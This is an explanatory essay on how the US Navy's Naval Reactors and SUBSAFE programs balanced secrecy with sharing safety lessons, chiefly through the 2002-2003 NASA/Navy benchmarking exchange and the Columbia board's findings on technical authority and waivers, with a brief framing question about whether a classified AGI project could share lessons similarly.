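# How Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE shared safety lessons from classified programs, and whether a classified AGI project could do the same

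## Naval Reactors, SUBSAFE and what the Navy keeps secret

Naval Reactors (NR) is the joint US Navy and Department of Energy organization responsible for every American naval reactor, from design to disposal. SUBSAFE, a separate Navy program begun in 1963, certifies that a submarine will stay watertight and can recover from flooding. The United States closely guards the details of its submarines and their reactors, but officials of both programs have explained to outsiders, at some length, how they prevent accidents. The best-known audience was NASA, which began a joint study with the Navy in August 2002. Another was the civilian nuclear industry.

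### Naval Reactors: one director, two departments

Hyman G. Rickover, then a Navy captain, founded NR. After the Second World War, he and a few colleagues went to the atomic laboratory at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to learn reactor technology, and he returned to Washington to argue for a nuclear submarine. On August 4, 1948, the Navy created a Nuclear Power Branch inside its Bureau of Ships and put Rickover in charge. By 1949 he had reached an agreement with the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that then controlled American nuclear work, which let him lead the effort for both the Navy and the commission. Westinghouse worked on a reactor cooled by pressurized water and General Electric on one cooled by liquid metal. USS *Nautilus* went to sea with the water-cooled reactor in 1955, and USS *Seawolf* with the metal-cooled one in 1957. Water proved the better choice, and every later American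 nuclear warship has used it. This history comes from a public overview by the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025), which is NR's formal name.

Rickover, the organization's founder, ran it for more than 33 years. On February 1, 1982, the year he retired, President Ronald Reagan signed Executive Order 12344, with the stated purpose of preserving the structure and practices developed under him (Reagan Library, 1982). The order divides the program into two units, one in the Department of Energy and one in the Navy, and requires the same person to head both. That director may be a civilian or a naval officer but must have a technical background and experience in naval nuclear propulsion. The President must approve the appointment, which lasts eight years unless the Secretaries of Energy and the Navy agree to shorten or extend it. An officer who takes the post is nominated for the rank of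 admiral. Within the Navy, the director reports directly to the Chief of Naval Operations, the service's senior officer. The director also has direct access to both secretaries.

The director has an unusually complete set of duties, covering research, design, construction, testing, operation, maintenance and disposal, as well as the selection and training of the people who run the plants. The director also sets and enforces the safety and radiation standards, whereas civilian power reactors have a separate regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Under the order, the director also oversees security and public information, so the official responsible for the safety of the reactors also oversees the protection of their secrets and what the public is told about them. The Department of Energy (2025) describes the same combination of duties in its budget request for fiscal 2026.

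Congress has since given the order the force of statute, in a 1984 defense act and again in the 1999 law that created the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Department of Energy agency that now houses NR's civilian half. Under the 1999 law, in title 50 of the U.S. Code, the order stands until a later law changes it, so a president could not withdraw it alone. Most recently, on December 18, 2025, Congress repealed one of the older provisions and put a near-identical one in title 10, which covers the armed forces. Counsel Stack's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* reproduces the new section online. NR's present director, Admiral William Houston, is also a deputy administrator of NNSA. Within the Navy, NR is part of the Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA), which designs, buys and maintains the Navy's ships.

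A small headquarters staff makes all the major technical decisions and posts its own representatives at the laboratories, shipyards and main contractors. Nearly 8,000 people work at the two main laboratories, Bettis and Knolls, and about 70,000 work at the six shipyards that build or service nuclear ships. NNSA's *FY 2026 Congressional Justification* (2025) requests $2.346 billion for the Department of Energy's share of the program's budget alone, up from $1.946 billion the year before.

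At the end of 2025 the Navy was operating 69 nuclear submarines, 12 nuclear aircraft carriers and 3 moored training ships, according to *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships* (Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender, 2026). The most recent reactor totals, from the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, run to December 2024, when NR was operating 97 reactors and had accumulated over 7,600 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year) and 177 million miles at sea. The program reports no reactor accidents in that time, and no release of radioactivity that harmed people or the environment.

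This claim is about reactors, not ships. Two American nuclear submarines have sunk with their reactors aboard, USS *Thresher* in 1963 and USS *Scorpion* in 1968. NR also compiles the record itself. Still, a serious release in a foreign harbor would be hard to hide, and American nuclear warships call at more than 150 ports in over 50 countries and dependencies.

### SUBSAFE: watertight integrity and nothing else

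NR and SUBSAFE have different jobs, though accounts of the Navy's safety culture often treat them as one. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan, whose office at NAVSEA held final authority over SUBSAFE's technical requirements, set out the program's limits for a congressional committee in October 2003. He gave its purpose as "maximum reasonable assurance of watertight integrity and recovery capability" (Sullivan 2003, *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*), where recovery means getting a flooding submarine back to the surface. SUBSAFE does not cover whether the submarine can carry out its mission, and other programs deal with fire, weapons and the reactor.

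Engineers apply this narrow purpose through the SUBSAFE certification boundary, which contains the structures, systems and components that keep the sea out or bring the submarine up. Diagrams in each submarine's boundary books show which items these are. Work inside the boundary must meet SUBSAFE's requirements for design, material, fabrication and testing, during construction and for the rest of the ship's life. NAVSEA has redrawn the boundary as submarines became better able to recover from flooding and as its control over materials improved.

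The Navy created SUBSAFE in June 1963, less than two months after the loss of *Thresher*, and issued the formal certification criterion that December. In 1974 it gathered the requirements into a single manual. SUBSAFE has no counterpart to NR's powerful director. Three parts of NAVSEA headquarters share the work, and none reports to another.

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, about one every three years. In the four decades from then to Sullivan's testimony it lost one, *Scorpion*, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. Mueller and colleagues' 2026 environmental report still lists only *Thresher* and *Scorpion* as nuclear submarines lost at sea, so the record has held for more than sixty years. It is harder to say how much of this to credit to SUBSAFE, because the earlier losses include many small, primitive boats from the first decades of submarining,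 and hulls, steel and training all improved during the same period. But the drop in losses is large, and no certified submarine has been lost.

### What is secret, and why a rival would want it

Several legal categories protect information about these ships, and they overlap.

The oldest is Restricted Data, which comes from the Atomic Energy Act. The 1954 version of the act defines it as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. The third heading covers naval reactors. Other information is ordinarily classified only when an official decides that its release would damage national security, but Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, until the government declassifies it. The government has declassified most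 of what concerns civilian power reactors, but much of the design of naval reactors remains secret.

Ordinary classification, which rests on presidential orders rather than the Atomic Energy Act, covers most of a submarine's other military secrets, such as how deep it can safely dive. The distinction matters when comparing the two programs because SUBSAFE deals mainly with hulls, pipes and valves, so its secrets are mostly of this ordinary kind.

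The third category, naval nuclear propulsion information, belongs to NR and overlaps the other two. It has a classified part, which can be Restricted Data or ordinary classified information, and an unclassified part that the Navy still withholds from the public and from foreign nationals who lack its permission. The category covers the design, arrangement, manufacture and testing of propulsion plants, as well as their operation, maintenance, repair and administration and the training of their crews. Safety lessons are likely to be about these last subjects. A lesson about how to train an operator or supervise a repair can therefore be controlled even if it contains no reactor physics, and someone at NR has to judge that it can be released.

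The United States shares naval nuclear propulsion information with close allies under formal agreements between governments. It has exchanged this information with the United Kingdom since the late 1950s, under a 1958 defense agreement. Under AUKUS, the partnership the two countries formed with Australia in 2021, NR is to help train Australians to run and maintain their own nuclear submarines.

A nuclear submarine can stay down at high speed until the crew's food runs out, and the fuel and core designs that make this possible are secret. A diesel submarine is fairly quiet on its batteries, but at any real speed they run down within hours, and it must then come up for air to recharge them. Newer systems that need no outside air can keep a boat under for weeks, but only if it moves very slowly. The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program puts the endurance of the first submarine core at about 62,000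 miles and that of today's at more than a million. The reactor in a *Virginia*-class attack submarine should last the ship's planned 33-year life without refueling. These figures are public, but a country trying to build its own nuclear fleet could save years of work by obtaining the secret designs.

Quietness may matter even more. A submarine survives by staying unheard, but its pumps, turbines and gears all make noise. Naval components must meet limits on radiated noise and withstand battle shock and rapid power changes that no civilian plant faces. A rival who learned how the Navy silences its machinery could copy the methods and work out what sounds to listen for. The stakes are higher still for the submarines that carry nuclear missiles, because they are the part of the American deterrent that an enemy is least able to find and destroy. An opponent who knew how deep American submarines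 can go would also know how deep its own torpedoes and sensors need to reach.

### What the Navy publishes all the same

NR has published information about its effects on people and the environment for sixty years. NNSA's *Naval Reactors annual reports* (2023) is the official page for the yearly reports, which cover radioactive waste and the environment, radiation exposure, and worker safety. The environmental reports go back to calendar year 1965. NR began publishing because it recognized early that people at home and abroad would accept nuclear ships in their harbors only if they believed the ships were safe.

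The environmental report is the most concrete of them. NR measures the long-lived gamma radioactivity that its ships and bases release within 12 miles of shore, and the total has been below 0.002 curie in every year since 1971. Mueller and colleagues compare that to the natural radioactivity in the top inch of soil on a half-acre lot. They report tritium, a weakly radioactive form of hydrogen, separately, at less than one curie a year near shore and less than 200 curies in all. They also give results for each harbor. In 2025 the Navy tested 1,306 sediment samples from 11 harbor areas for cobalt-60, the main radioactive product of its reactors' cooling systems, and detected none. A companion report, the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program's *U.S. Navy Report of Environmental Monitoring in Sasebo, Yokosuka, and Nakagusuku Wan* (2026), covers three ports in Japan, and the Japanese foreign ministry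 posts it on its website.

Two more reports deal with radiation doses. One covers the fleet and shipyards; the other is the Department of Energy's *Occupational Radiation Exposure from Naval Reactors' DOE Facilities* (2026). In the first, Mueller, Caskey and Bradford (2026), in *Occupational Radiation Exposure from U.S. Naval Nuclear Plants and Their Support Facilities*, put the combined dose of everyone monitored in 2025 at about 2 percent of its 1966 peak, although the Navy now operates 17 percent more nuclear ships. Nobody has received more than 2 rem in a year since 1979. (The rem is a unit of radiation dose, and the federal limit for workers is 5 a year.)

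The dose report also includes things that NR might have preferred to leave out. It describes a study of a limited population that found a slight rise in leukemia risk with dose. It also has a table of compensation claims, and NR admits in a footnote that the table was incomplete until 2020, when it found 73 missing claims, 43 of them successful. But according to another footnote, NR has left new veterans' claims out of the table since 2023 because it considers the government's awards scientifically unjustified. In 2025 alone there were 1,640 such claims and 128 awards, while the table lists 73 awards for the program's entire history. The headline total of 1,902 claims therefore excludes these newer veterans' claims, which readers can learn only from the small print.

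Counts of mishaps have a similar weakness, though for a better reason. NR treats anything involving radiation "that could have been done better" as a deficiency. It classes the more serious deficiencies as incidents, which the director reviews. Over the years it has deliberately lowered the threshold for an incident so that staff would keep reporting ever smaller errors. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that the number of incidents therefore cannot show whether safety has improved.

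The worker safety report, *Occupational Safety, Health, and Occupational Medicine Report* (Mueller, Gang and Petit, 2026), covers ordinary injuries at NR's laboratories and training sites, but not at the shipyards, which other parts of the Navy cover. It gives a rate of 0.73 recordable injuries and illnesses per 200,000 hours worked in 2025. The rate for American industry in general was 2.6 in 2024. NR's Department of Energy sites have had no work-related death in 40 years.

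Nearly all of this information is about results, though the reports also describe NR's training and layers of inspection in general terms. It can reassure people in a harbor town, but an engineer at another organization could not learn much from a table of doses about how a particular failure happened or how to prevent the next one. To teach that, the Navy had to discuss its own practices and mistakes.

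A classified AGI project would face the same problem. Such a project would be run or controlled by a government trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people), and its methods and models would be state secrets. Other developers of similar systems would want to know what had gone wrong inside it, but its security rules would discourage anyone from telling them. NR and SUBSAFE are worth studying because they have had to balance safety and secrecy for decades, and much of what they chose to share is public.

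## How the Navy opened its safety practices to NASA

The Navy discussed its own practices and mistakes at length with NASA in a joint study, the NASA/Navy Benchmarking Exchange. (Benchmarking means comparing an organization's methods with those of another that does similar work well.) Sean O'Keefe, NASA's administrator, proposed the study in a letter to the Secretary of the Navy in 2002. O'Keefe had once held that post and had watched the submarine force stay safe while its budget and shipbuilding shrank. NASA was short of money too, and it was considering nuclear power and propulsion for spacecraft. The joint team first met more than five months before the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on February 1, 2003, so the exchange was not a response to that accident.

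### SUBSAFE first, August to December 2002

NASA (2002), the interim report on the exchange, reprinted a short plan that had accompanied O'Keefe's letter. NASA staff would visit Navy sites, draft a factual account for the Navy to review, and then deliver a final report to O'Keefe. On security, the planners had so far only proposed a dedicated liaison officer and asked what clearance the team would need. They hoped to finish that summer, but the work took much longer.

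The team held its first meeting at the Washington Navy Yard from August 13 to 15, 2002. A senior official from NASA's safety office and another from NAVSEA's submarine safety office co-led it. NASA's members included staff from three of its space centers and a retired rear admiral, Walter Cantrell.

They agreed to examine five topics:

- organization, or who is responsible for what
- safety requirements
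- implementation, or how people carry out those requirements in daily work
- verification, or how someone else checks that they did
- certification, the formal decision that a submarine is ready for sea

The team examined each topic separately for new submarines and for submarines in maintenance. It later used the same five topics for Naval Reactors, so readers could compare the two Navy programs and NASA.

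In September the NASA members sat in on a three-day meeting of the officials who run SUBSAFE at headquarters, in the shipyards and in the fleet. They then watched NAVSEA audit Electric Boat, the submarine builder in Groton, Connecticut, and the Navy office that supervises it. In October they returned to Groton to study design and construction, and spent three days in the Portsmouth area, mostly at the naval shipyard in Kittery, Maine, which overhauls submarines. Watching an audit provides better evidence than hearing a briefing about one, although Electric Boat's staff presumably knew they were being observed by visitors.

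The Navy also gave NASA at least 60 documents, which NASA lists in an appendix. They include the SUBSAFE requirements manual, which was marked "For Official Use Only", and maintenance standards that the Navy does not release to foreign nationals. The team could study the actual rules and publish a description of how they worked. The public can read the documents' titles and markings, but not the documents themselves.

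NASA presented the interim report to O'Keefe on December 20, 2002. The team had been impressed by the Navy's clear safety requirements, which program managers could not change on their own, and by its separate office for checking compliance. It listed ten "potential opportunities" for NASA, cautiously worded as things NASA "may wish" to do or consider. The team added that it did not mean to imply that NASA's existing safety processes were inadequate.

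The interim report has less than two pages on Naval Reactors, which had given the team only one briefing, an overview on October 1. The team did not investigate fire or weapons safety.

### *Columbia* and the Naval Reactors phase

NASA hosted the second phase, which began in January 2003. About 40 people from NAVSEA spent the week of January 13 at Kennedy Space Center in Florida, learning how NASA prepared and launched the shuttle. *Columbia* took off from there that week, on January 16. On January 30 the NASA team met NR in Washington to plan further sessions.

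Two days later *Columbia* broke up on its way back to Earth, and all seven astronauts died. A piece of insulating foam had hit the left wing during launch. NASA and the Navy suspended the exchange until mid-April, and the Navy's next trips to NASA, scheduled for early February, did not take place.

When work resumed, NR invited NASA to a training session on the space shuttle *Challenger*, which was destroyed in 1986 after a rubber seal, called an O-ring, failed in one of its booster rockets. NR had been teaching its staff about the accident since 1996, and more than 5,000 people had taken the three-hour course. The NASA team attended the 143rd presentation on May 15, 2003. A materials engineer from the Knolls laboratory explained how the seal failed and what happened before the launch. The laboratory's general manager then led a discussion, much of it about managers' duty to seek out minority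 opinions. Admiral Frank Bowman, then NR's director, told the visitors that NR had changed nothing in the course because of *Columbia* or for NASA's benefit.

NASA (2003) describes the session in its second report on the exchange and counts 15 senior NASA managers there in addition to the team. Sullivan later told Congress that there were 45. Adding the team's members to the 15 would not easily explain the difference, which is not important here.

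The most detailed discussions took place on June 9 and 13 and were partly classified. NR's staff went through the five topics and described the tools and techniques they used to keep reactors safe, and how well these had worked. The public report, dated July 15, 2003, lists the topics of these sessions and describes NR's methods in general terms. For example, it explains that most of NR's technical requirements are classified but that they emphasize defense in depth, meaning that several things must go wrong before a reactor becomes unsafe. It does not describe the valves, pumps or limits that put this principle into practice.

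The evidence for this second phase is thinner than for the first. NASA lists five sessions that NR hosted, scheduled for a total of about 25 hours, including the *Challenger* course and the introductory briefing. The list includes no visits to a reactor or to either of NR's laboratories. The team had seen SUBSAFE auditors and shipyard workers at work, but for NR it relied mostly on what senior staff said in meetings. NR's account may well be accurate, but the team had fewer chances to check it.

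The team postponed a planned discussion with NR about software, including how the Navy designs mechanical backups and overrides for it. The team had also planned to observe a SUBSAFE certification audit of the submarine USS *Asheville* in February 2003, but by July it still had not observed an audit of that kind. Two agreements were in preparation, one to let NASA and the Navy take part in each other's audits and another to let them join each other's engineering investigations.

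Some of this had moved forward by late October, when Sullivan reported that 18 NAVSEA software experts had just spent a week with their NASA counterparts. But this was a Navy visit to NASA, so it did not fill the gap on NR's software. The two agreements were by then in final preparation, and the agencies had signed a third on sharing data about supplier quality. It is unclear whether a later volume covered NR's software or any joint audits. The interim report had promised a final joint report for August or September 2003, but at the end of October Sullivan was still calling the exchange ongoing. He also acknowledged that it had so far been lopsided, consisting almost entirely of the Navy describing itself to NASA.

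### Who signed for what

A signature page near the front of each report shows how responsibility for the contents was divided. Three people signed the July 2003 report: J. Steven Newman, who led the NASA team; Storm Kauffman, NR's director of reactor safety and analysis; and A. H. Ford Jr., deputy director of NAVSEA's submarine safety office. They stated that they had helped develop the description of the Navy's practices and the comparison with NASA, and had verified the accuracy of both. The recommendations came afterwards, and the signature page identifies them as the consensus of the core NASA team. The December report divided responsibility the same way, with one team leader signing for NASA and one for the Navy.

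This arrangement made it easier to protect secrets because NASA did not have to judge alone what it could safely publish. Navy staff checked the interim report for accuracy and supplied clearer wording in many places. The signature page mentions only accuracy, but an official approving a description of a reactor program will also notice a sentence that reveals too much. The recommendations posed less risk because they were about NASA and the team could base them on facts the Navy had already agreed to publish.

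It also let both sides be more candid. Navy officials could describe what they did without telling another agency how to run itself or taking responsibility for advice that might turn out badly there. NASA's team could recommend things that the Navy might have thought unwise. Because the Navy had signed the comparison, a NASA manager who disliked it could not easily claim that the team had misunderstood how submarines are built.

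Parts of the comparison were unflattering to NASA. In the interim report, NASA and the Navy agreed that NASA's safety offices had some conflicting roles, because the same offices advised projects, worked for them and were supposed to check them independently. They also agreed that NASA had not made the *Challenger* accident a formal part of its training, although the Navy had.

The signatures could not guarantee that the account was complete. The Navy could have used its review to remove embarrassing facts as well as secret ones, and readers would not have known. Nobody from outside the two agencies signed. Joint signatures protect well against misunderstanding, but much less well against two organizations softening their criticism of each other out of politeness.

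### What the *Columbia* board took from the comparison

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) came out in August, about six weeks after the second NASA report. The board concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam. In chapter 7 it compared NASA with three organizations that had mostly avoided accidents: SUBSAFE, NR, and the Aerospace Corporation, a federally funded research center that checks Air Force rockets before launch.

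The board noted that O'Keefe had started the exchange before the accident, and it clearly drew on the results. Its first point about SUBSAFE repeats a line in the interim report almost word for word, saying that the requirements are well documented and achievable with few waivers (formal permissions to depart from them). The board then added, more bluntly, that NASA's requirements were more easily waived. It also cited the *Challenger* course and gave NASA credit for its interest in the nuclear Navy.

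The two groups differed most in the conclusions they drew. In December 2002, the NASA team described the Navy's technical authority, the office that sets technical requirements for submarines and decides when to allow departures from them. The team thought it "may not be practical" for NASA to centralize authority this way and suggested an independent office to check compliance instead. By July 2003, after the Columbia accident, the team was asking NASA to consider a stronger role for independent engineers and a kind of technical appeals court, where people could raise safety concerns before they had all the data to support them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board went further. It wanted an independent technical authority to own the requirements and any waivers, and to have as much say as the program managers, who have to consider cost and schedule.

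The description of SUBSAFE hardly changed in those eight months, while the conclusions became much firmer. The board could reuse the facts without accepting NASA's first, cautious reading of them, which is a reason to keep facts separate from advice. The episode also shows that a good description can accomplish little by itself. O'Keefe had the interim report 27 days before *Columbia*'s launch, too late to reorganize anything, and the report gave him no reason to think the matter was urgent.

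The Navy's record is limited evidence for the board's recommendation of an independent technical authority. The board chose three organizations because they were successful and then looked for what they had in common. It did not look for organizations that had such an authority and still suffered serious accidents, so the comparison cannot show how much the authority contributed to their success. The board gave a rough statistical comparison only for the Aerospace Corporation. Of the expendable rockets Aerospace checked, 2.9 percent failed, against 14.6 percent in the commercial sector, but the rockets and their builders may have differed in other ways. The board had stronger evidence about what was wrong at NASA, because it had investigated the accident and interviewed the people involved.

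Those interviews also showed the weakness of relying on an organization's own account. NASA officials at first told the board that any employee could stop an operation at the slightest sign of trouble, but the board found that this "did not reflect reality". The board had no comparable investigation of the Navy to draw on.

### The hearing of October 29, 2003

Two months later the House Science Committee called both Navy programs to testify at a hearing on NASA's organization and management after *Columbia*. The committee's *Full Committee Hearing* (2003) lists four witnesses: Bowman, Sullivan, Ray Johnson of the Aerospace Corporation and Deborah Grubbe, a safety executive at the chemical company DuPont. The chairman, Representative Sherwood Boehlert, supported the board's call for an independent technical authority. In *Rep. Boehert Opening Statement at Hearing on NASA's Organizational and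 Management Challenges*, he pointed out that earlier reviews, including the commission on the *Challenger* accident, had recommended something similar.

Sullivan spoke openly to the committee about the Navy's failures, including the loss of *Thresher*. The submarine had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure, and during its last overhaul the shipyard tested 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new technique. Fourteen percent were substandard. If the rest were similar, more than 400 joints were bad, and the Navy thinks at least one gave way and flooded the engine room. Sullivan also described a lapse in SUBSAFE in the 1980s, when reviewers found that past success had made people complacent and that they had begun to treat standards as goals. He said he still worried about whether NAVSEA would soon have enough engineers to oversee submarine work properly. He could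 share all this without revealing how deep a modern submarine can dive or how its systems are laid out.

Bowman was equally careful to separate describing his own program from advising NASA. He told the House Committee on Science that he had no first-hand knowledge of the accident and was no expert on spacecraft or NASA, so he considered himself unqualified to judge the causes or suggest changes (Bowman, 2003, *2003 Bowman Testimony House Committee on Science*). However, he had read the board's report and thought the committee might draw useful conclusions from his description of NR. A private association of NR alumni has posted the testimony with a summary in which Bowman suggests that NASA might benefit from adopting some of NR's practices, which makes his advice sound more direct than it was. He kept to the signature page's division, in which the Navy answered for the facts and others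 decided what to do about them.

The committee's members were less reserved. Boehlert said NASA's first ideas for reorganizing itself fell well short, according to a press release on the hearing (SpaceRef, *Space Station Incident Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization*). The senior Democrat, Ralph Hall, said the testimony had strengthened his belief in independent oversight.

Bowman's evidence supported that conclusion less clearly than Sullivan's. Three NAVSEA offices share SUBSAFE's work. One manages submarine programs, another sets the technical requirements and the third checks compliance. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board had described NR as also separating technical authority from program management, which is true in the sense that the officials who manage submarine construction do not control NR. But inside NR one person is responsible for both, and Bowman told the committee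 that he was the chief safety officer as well as the head of the program.

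## Technical authority: who may waive a safety requirement

Technical authority is the power to set technical requirements and approve departures from them. For submarines, Sullivan told Congress, NAVSEA formally gives this power to an individual expert in each technical area, who sets the standards and makes binding decisions about them. If a part falls short of a standard, the expert has to identify the risk, decide whether to accept it and answer for the decision. NASA noted in the interim report that Sullivan's office had delegated to certain shipyards the power to rule on departures from SUBSAFE requirements within specified limits, partly because NAVSEA was losing staff.

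Under a NAVSEA instruction, the technical authorities identify the acceptable options, and the program manager, who has to deliver the submarine on time and within budget, picks one. The manager can choose the cheapest or quickest option but cannot add others to the list.

A safety office that only advises is much weaker. Its staff can examine the same part and object to it in writing, but the program manager can go ahead anyway. This difference matters when the safety staff want to stop something and the manager does not. It is easy to miss while everyone agrees, because both kinds of office attend the same meetings and read the same documents.

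NR does not fit exactly into either category. The head of its Reactor Safety and Analysis section manages no reactor equipment and so has little reason to trade safety for cost, but the section cannot block a decision by itself. It is one of about 25 sections at headquarters, and the engineers in charge of each system stay responsible for its safety even after the safety section has agreed. The safety committees at NR's two laboratories have even less power. They can comment on proposals but not approve or reject them, and the laboratory's general manager settles any dispute. NR's managers prefer this arrangement because they want engineers to treat safety as their own job. The general manager at Knolls warned that outside reviews do not reduce the responsibility of the people doing the work.

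### How NR approves a change

NR makes its technical decisions by letter, and every letter goes through a process called concurrence. NASA's second report describes this process in more detail than almost anything else about NR.

A proposed change usually starts at a laboratory. Suppose engineers at Bettis want to change how crews test a pump. They write a letter recommending the change, and the laboratory's experts in all the related disciplines review it. The engineers must not ask headquarters beforehand whether it would agree, because NR wants the laboratory's own judgment. If anyone at the laboratory disagrees, the letter has to include the objection and explain why the engineers did not follow it. If the objection concerns reactor safety, the engineers must also discuss it with the general manager. They then send the letter to everyone with an interest, including people at the other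 laboratory.

At headquarters the letter goes to the engineer responsible for that equipment, who is on the lowest of four levels of authority. The engineer asks other sections for comments, consults more experienced colleagues and often goes back to the laboratory several times with questions. The engineer then decides whether to approve the recommendation, approve it with comments or reject it, and writes a reply. NR expects this reply to be the engineer's best effort, not a draft.

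The engineer circulates the reply inside headquarters before sending it. Some recipients must concur, while others only receive a copy. The engineer draws up both lists and could leave out a difficult critic, but anyone who receives a copy can ask for more people to be added to the concurrence list. The project officers, NR's equivalent of program managers, have a particular duty to check for missing names. The Admiral, the director of NR, receives a copy on pink paper at the same time. If the Admiral questions the reply, it cannot go out until the engineer and the engineer's section head have cleared it with the Admiral.

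Each reviewer must judge whether the action is satisfactory in the reviewer's own discipline and whether it is suitable overall. Having to judge the whole action makes it harder for a welding specialist, for example, to approve the weld while ignoring doubts about the rest.

When a reviewer objects, the reviewer and the engineer who wrote the letter try to settle it, and their section heads step in if they cannot. If they still disagree, the objectors write a dissent. The Admiral then discusses the letter and the dissent with them and either asks for more evaluation or decides. If the letter changes substantially, its author must go back to the people who have already agreed. Even after the letter goes out, NR expects the laboratories and shipyards that receive it to raise any technical objections.

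NR does not allow action by email, and staff must write down any official information they exchange by telephone. NR has a faster procedure for sudden equipment problems, but it also requires a written record and the necessary reviews. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board contrasted this with practice at NASA, where officials repeatedly gave investigators presentation slides instead of technical reports. Engineers and their readers are more likely to notice a gap in an argument when it is written out in full.

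The process also has drawbacks. It needs many qualified people, and NR had about 300 engineers at headquarters alone. It relies heavily on the director, who has to read a great deal of paper and must want to hear bad news. Bowman said he was uncomfortable if he heard no differing opinions on an important decision, but a less receptive director could discourage dissent without changing any rules. NASA's description doesn't give the number of written dissents or how often the Admiral sided with the dissenters, so we can't tell from it whether engineers use their freedom to object.

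### SUBSAFE's three offices

SUBSAFE has no one in the Admiral's position. A program manager who wants to depart from one of its requirements needs the agreement of both the technical authority and the safety office that checks compliance.

The three meet when a submarine is ready for sea trials. The program manager presents a senior official with the evidence that the work meets SUBSAFE's requirements, and representatives of the other two offices attend. Any of the three can stop the process until someone resolves the problem. The official who certifies the submarine must also discuss any dissenting opinions and confirm that all three agree.

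NAVSEA rarely waives SUBSAFE's main requirements for new submarines. It is more flexible about submarines already in service, since something may break at sea and the crew still has to get home. Even then, NAVSEA may attach conditions, such as limiting the submarine's depth or speed until the repair, or requiring the repair as soon as the submarine reaches port. These conditions restore part of the lost safety margin but make the submarine less useful, which gives the program a reason to fix the fault.

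The three offices were less separate than this description suggests. The safety office and the managers responsible for submarines in service belonged to the same NAVSEA directorate. In late 2002, Rear Admiral Phil Davis headed both that directorate and the organization that bought new submarines, so the safety office and the managers of new construction ultimately answered to him. By February 2003, a reorganization had split his two jobs. The technical authority was in a different directorate throughout, which made it the more secure of the two checks.

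The safety office also became independent only in September 1985, 22 years after SUBSAFE began, and the Navy had lost no certified submarine in that time. Three fully separate offices therefore cannot explain the program's early record, although the Navy had audited SUBSAFE work since 1963. The new office's audits did help uncover the complacency of the 1980s, when people had begun to treat standards as goals.

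### Requirements and goals

In the shuttle program, treating requirements as goals was closer to normal practice. NASA's second report describes two ways to write a safety requirement. SUBSAFE and NR set the minimum needed for safety, make sure engineers can achieve it, and then insist on it. NASA set more ambitious requirements, knowing that parts of the shuttle would fail to meet many of them. When a part fell short, the program manager signed a waiver recording the reasons for accepting the risk.

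NASA's approach has some merit. An ambitious target can lead designers to do better, and to get a waiver they must explain in writing why a remaining danger is acceptable. A program with easily achievable requirements might need no waivers and still be unsafe. But NASA's approach only works if people examine each waiver carefully and do something to reduce the risk, which becomes much harder as waivers accumulate.

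In 2003, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted 4,222 items on the shuttle whose failure could destroy the vehicle and kill the crew. About three in four of them, 3,233, had waivers. More than 36 percent of those waivers, at least 1,160, had not been reviewed in the past ten years. NASA granted a waiver whenever it could not redesign or replace a critical part, so the high totals do not show that managers were careless. Some of these dangers may have been unavoidable in any shuttle. But the assumptions behind an old waiver may be out of date, and the board took the lack of review as a sign that NASA was not tracking how the risks changed.

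The reasoning behind waivers was also a problem. The board quoted a 1988 review written after the *Challenger* accident, which found that NASA had few consistent criteria for granting waivers. The arguments for keeping a risky part seemed biased toward proving it safe and sometimes ignored significant evidence against it.

The people best placed to object had little power. The program manager chaired the board that considered changes to the shuttle's requirements. Directors of engineering, safety, mission operations and flight crews could make recommendations to it, but none had a veto. The program also paid for much of the safety work at the space centers, so safety staff depended on the program they were supposed to check. At Johnson Space Center, one safety official represented the center, the shuttle program and NASA headquarters at important points in the process. The Columbia Accident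 Investigation Board concluded that this official was in effect expected to independently assess his own activities.

The Navy could insist on its requirements partly because it had more chances to get them right. NR had built 27 reactor plant designs in about 50 years, and each new class of submarine started from the specifications of earlier ones. SUBSAFE's original criterion went through 37 changes in its first 11 years. When a requirement proved unsuitable, the Navy could often rewrite it for everyone instead of waiving it for one ship. NASA had a single type of shuttle and much less operating experience, so it was harder for its engineers to know in advance what was achievable.

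### One disputed waiver, decided three ways

After studying the Navy, NASA's team sketched three models for making safety decisions, which it called the long table, the round table and the triangle. The shuttle program resembled the long table, NR the round table and SUBSAFE the triangle, although none matched its model exactly.

An invented case shows how they differ. A valve must withstand 1,500 pounds per square inch, but one batch withstands only 1,450. Replacements will take two months. The program manager thinks the shortfall is trivial and wants a waiver. A materials engineer suspects a flaw in the metal that will get worse with use, but does not yet have the data to prove it.

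At the long table, the program manager decides and everyone else advises. The manager asks the engineer for evidence, hears that there is none yet, and signs the waiver. The engineer's superiors can appeal. In the shuttle program, they could go to the director of their space center, the officials above the program manager, or NASA's head of safety. But they would be challenging a decision already made, with only a suspicion to support them. This arrangement is fast, and it is clear who is responsible if the valve fails.

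At the round table, everyone has an equal right to refuse to concur. If the engineer refuses, the waiver has to wait. If the section heads cannot resolve the dispute, the engineer writes a dissent, and the director considers it alongside the manager's case. The director might order tests on the metal or grant the waiver anyway. The engineer has no more data than before, but the missing data now delays the waiver instead of the objection. The drawbacks are that many people can cause delay and that one person still makes the final decision.

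In the triangle, three managers must all agree to a waiver. In NASA's version, these would be the project manager, an independent technical authority and an independent safety authority. The engineer needs to persuade only one of the two independent authorities. The technical authority might refuse the waiver, or approve it only if the submarine stays in shallower water until the new valves arrive. If the three cannot agree, the dispute goes to someone senior to all of them. In the Navy, this was an assistant secretary for a new submarine and the commander of NAVSEA for one in overhaul, although most disputes never reached them.

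The triangle protects better than the round table against a manager in a hurry, because the manager's own superior cannot simply overrule the other two. But it gives the engineer less power. If the technical and safety authorities both side with the manager, the engineer has no vote, whereas at NR a single reviewer's dissent goes to the Admiral.

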